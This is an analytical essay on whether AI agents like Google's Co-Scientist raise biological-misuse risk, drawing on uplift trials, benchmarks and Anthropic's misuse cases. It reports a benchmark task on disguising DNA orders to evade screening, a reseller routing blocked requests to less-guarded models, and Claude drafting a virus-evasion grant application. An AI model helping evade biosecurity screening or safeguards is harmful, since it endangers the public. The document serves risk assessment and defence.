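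For prevention, Google DeepMind is adapting its SynthID watermark so that companies that make DNA to order can screen for risky AI-generated sequences. For detection, it uses AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, to make the analysis of genetic samples faster and cheaper. For response, it gives trusted researchers access to its latest systems so they can design vaccines and other countermeasures faster. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* adds that Google DeepMind supports mandatory screening of DNA orders in the United States.

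Other AI developers and the British government make similar arguments. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* calls for giving advanced capabilities to responsible defenders while developing safeguards. In October 2026 the UK announced a laboratory that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats. The lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). 24matins' *OpenAI, Anthropic et DeepMind rejoignent l’effort britannique pour la biosécurité* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among its supporters.

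The defensive argument is strongest for measures such as DNA screening and outbreak detection, which help no matter which model an attacker uses. It is weaker as a reason to give the public a highly capable model, because defenders can have access without everyone else having it. Google's programme works through trusted partners, and Axios reports that Google classes their access to its models and agents as low-risk restricted release. The programme's announcement does not name Co-Scientist, but if Google offered those partners Co-Scientist running on a new Gemini model, footnote 4 could allow it to do so without a capability assessment.

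## Whether a hypothesis-generating agent adds uplift

Google has not published a measurement of Co-Scientist's uplift, and very few outside writers on biological misuse discuss the system by name. Most write about language models or AI agents in general, and they disagree partly because they have different users and tasks in mind. As David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing."

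### Users, stages and baselines

Uplift depends on the user. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and a state laboratory's from 4% to 6%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the laboratory's only by half, but the laboratory gains 2 percentage points and the novice 0.09.

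Whether Co-Scientist adds uplift also depends on the stage of the work. It proposes ideas and experiments but doesn't obtain materials or handle cells, so a trial of novices at the laboratory bench is only indirect evidence about it.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Most trials compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet, and Google's framework similarly measures uplift against a world without generative AI. These comparisons capture the total effect of AI. Isolating what Co-Scientist adds requires comparing it with an ordinary chat assistant, which most of its potential users already have. The same system could show large uplift over the internet alone and almost none over a chat assistant.

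### A calculation with three stages

An invented example shows why the stage matters. Suppose a project succeeds only if three stages all succeed. The first stands for finding a workable idea and the other two for later work, and their chances of success are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The overall chance is

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1%. An AI system that raises the first chance to 0.9 raises the total to 1.8%. One that raises the second to 0.3 raises the total to 3%, although it adds only half as much to the stage it helps with. Even a system that always found a workable idea could only double the total, to 2%, whereas perfect help with the second stage would raise it to 10%.

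The formula holds only if the stages are independent, and real stages aren't. A better idea can make later work easier, for example by avoiding a difficult technique. If the system that raises the first chance to 0.9 also doubles the second, to 0.2, the overall chance becomes 3.6%, which is more than direct help with the second stage achieved. Co-Scientist probably has some effect of this kind, because testability is one of its default criteria for a good hypothesis.

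Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose the one person in ten who can complete the second stage has training that guarantees success at the third. A randomly chosen person's overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 5%, and nearly all the risk comes from trained people. The calculation leaves out severity too. An idea generator could make a successful attack worse without making success more likely.

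### The case for little added uplift

The most common reason to expect little uplift is that the lab work is harder than coming up with ideas. After a discussion with fellow epidemiologist Claire Dillavou, Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI makes knowledge easier to get, but people still have to grow, modify and handle dangerous organisms. Jetelina expects this physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The article is about AI in general, and it leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time.

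The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without safety classifiers. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

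The models did seem to help with smaller steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The language-model group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one.

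Participants with language models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the next question. A ranked list of hypotheses from Co-Scientist would pose the same problem for them. When Google validated Co-Scientist's drug proposals, experts chose which ones to test.

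Planning studies have found little biological uplift either. Chan and colleagues cite two early ones, an OpenAI test with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study for Amazon, with usable results from 527 participants with limited technical training. They wrote attack plans with either a pre-release model or the internet only, and experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The study found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

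To count as material uplift in the study, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert predictions.

Gupta and colleagues also gave participants the harmful agent and the target in advance, and Hong and colleagues set the goals of their laboratory tasks. Both studies therefore left out the choice of what to pursue, the part of the work closest to Co-Scientist's purpose.

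A separate reason to expect little added uplift is that chat assistants already provide much of the same help. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued that ordinary frontier models were already better than human scientists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Chan and colleagues report that, on the test behind such claims, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Co-Scientist's modest lead over the reasoning models of early 2025 also suggests that it adds little. But this argument is no reassurance about AI as a whole, since it implies that Co-Scientist would add little partly because the models people already have can do so much.

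### The case for real uplift

Hong and colleagues are among the few outside researchers to discuss Co-Scientist in relation to uplift. They cite Google's work on it as one of several demonstrations of AI systems helping trained researchers, and suggest that expertise may explain why their own novices gained so little. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In their trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped, though almost all the participants were close to beginners.

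*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the view that experts benefit. It describes AI "co-scientists" as systems that can meaningfully support top scientists and rediscover unpublished findings. Co-Scientist's gene-transfer result fits that description, although its novelty is disputed. The report leaves open whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables people with little knowledge. It also notes that most evaluations test one tool at a time, so they could overestimate or underestimate the risk from a workflow that combines several.

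Much of the public concern is about less skilled people. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70% of respondents to an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists said AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Respondents saw the chief threat as a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a similar warning, made in April 2026 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, that better AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a team at RAND is studying whether AI agents have this effect.

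The survey measures opinion, and none of these warnings is specifically about generating hypotheses. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between lowering barriers, where AI helps people use existing biological methods, and raising the ceiling of harm, where AI helps sophisticated people do something new. The first requires no scientific advance. Co-Scientist is more relevant to the second, because it looks for new connections in the literature on behalf of trained users.

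Language models also help far more with work on a computer than with work at a bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

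Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. An agent might close part of this gap. Co-Scientist needs only a goal to start, then plans its own searches and criticises its own drafts, so its results should depend less on skilled prompting. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare agents with chat assistants.

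In their review, Chan and colleagues describe something closer to a direct test, in which junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system that helps plan experiments and write protocols. They do not say how similar researchers fared with an ordinary chat assistant.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do without a human user. It gave eight frontier models software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising a DNA order so that it passes screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. Every model beat the median expert on all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on the robot task in all ten runs.

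The benchmark measures the ability of agents rather than uplift to people, and its detailed results are less alarming for a hypothesis generator than its headline result. The models did best where published methods existed and worst on the screening task, which has no published solution. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are weaker at conceptual leaps. This weakness matters for Co-Scientist because its main purpose is to propose new ideas. However, its rounds of criticism and revision are meant to compensate for that weakness, and Liu and colleagues did not test such scaffolding.

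In their tests, the prompt for the screening task hid its purpose, but the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI detected the danger and refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused. If Co-Scientist runs on a similar model, it would have to rely more on its own checks to catch requests like this one.

The argument also rests on speed. Co-Scientist needed only two days for its gene-transfer hypothesis, and someone who can search that quickly can try more ideas. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is almost 10%. But each attempt takes laboratory time and materials, so quicker ideas alone would not make ten attempts possible. A well-equipped laboratory could make much better use of quicker ideas than an individual could.

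### Anthropic's five cases

Trials can't show whether trained scientists with worrying projects use AI for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence that they do. It describes five cases in which practicing scientists used Claude, the company's language model, for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not allege that any of them intended harm.

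Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, a reseller gave virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked their request for help with a grant application, and the reseller later redirected sensitive requests to models with looser safeguards. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning studies, analysing data and prioritising experiments. The classifiers confined this work to weaker models. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical.

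In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingency strategies. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases involved designing toxins, largely for therapeutic purposes. Most of that work also went ahead, because Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep known weapons away from novices, not to judge new research by experts.

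The hour-long grant application is the case most like a Co-Scientist run. It shows that a general model could already produce a hypothesis and a plan to test it, which weakens the claim that a specialised agent is needed. It doesn't show that the hypothesis was good, or how long the applicant would have taken without help. Anthropic estimated the uplift in all five cases itself, without a comparison group.

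Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such work is. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. Jetelina likewise thinks they show faster access to knowledge, but that the physical obstacles remain.

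The cases are stronger evidence about who wants this help. Several of the researchers had links to state programmes, and they reached Claude despite Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic says it could once show that its models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it no longer can. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, because a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent. Google took a similar approach when it restricted the release of Co-Scientist in 2025, but the cases also show how resellers can get around access controls.

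### Automated laboratories

If laboratory work is the bottleneck, automating it would weaken the main argument that the agent adds little uplift. The Frontier Model Forum says agents could further reduce the expertise needed for advanced research, for example by using cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely. Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts would prefer specialised research tools, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, to agents that plan and act on their own.

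Liu and colleagues tested one small part of this process by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three attempts produced the intended sequence. A person still loaded the scripts, told the model where the materials were and passed error messages back to it. Chan and colleagues describe a more independent system, BioMARS, in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did by hand. Cell culture is one of the skills many of the novices in Hong's study struggled to learn.

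On 16 October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described a closed loop in which AI agents propose molecules, laboratory robots test them, and the agents use the results to choose what to propose next. The team used the loop to find proteins that bind strongly to cancer targets. In Co-Scientist's published design, people still run the experiments and decide what to do with the results. A closed loop would take over some of that work, including part of the choice among hypotheses that now requires an expert.

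Automation would also make good ideas more valuable. In the three-stage example, better ideas raised the overall chance of success from 1% to 1.8%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. If a robot raised the chance of success at the third stage from 0.2 to 0.8, the same improvement in ideas would raise the overall chance from 4% to 7.2%, a gain of 3.2 points. So far the demonstrations cover well-understood procedures in equipped laboratories, with materials people supplied. Someone who wanted to misuse such a system would still need access to the laboratory and the materials, and the companies that sell these can check their customers.
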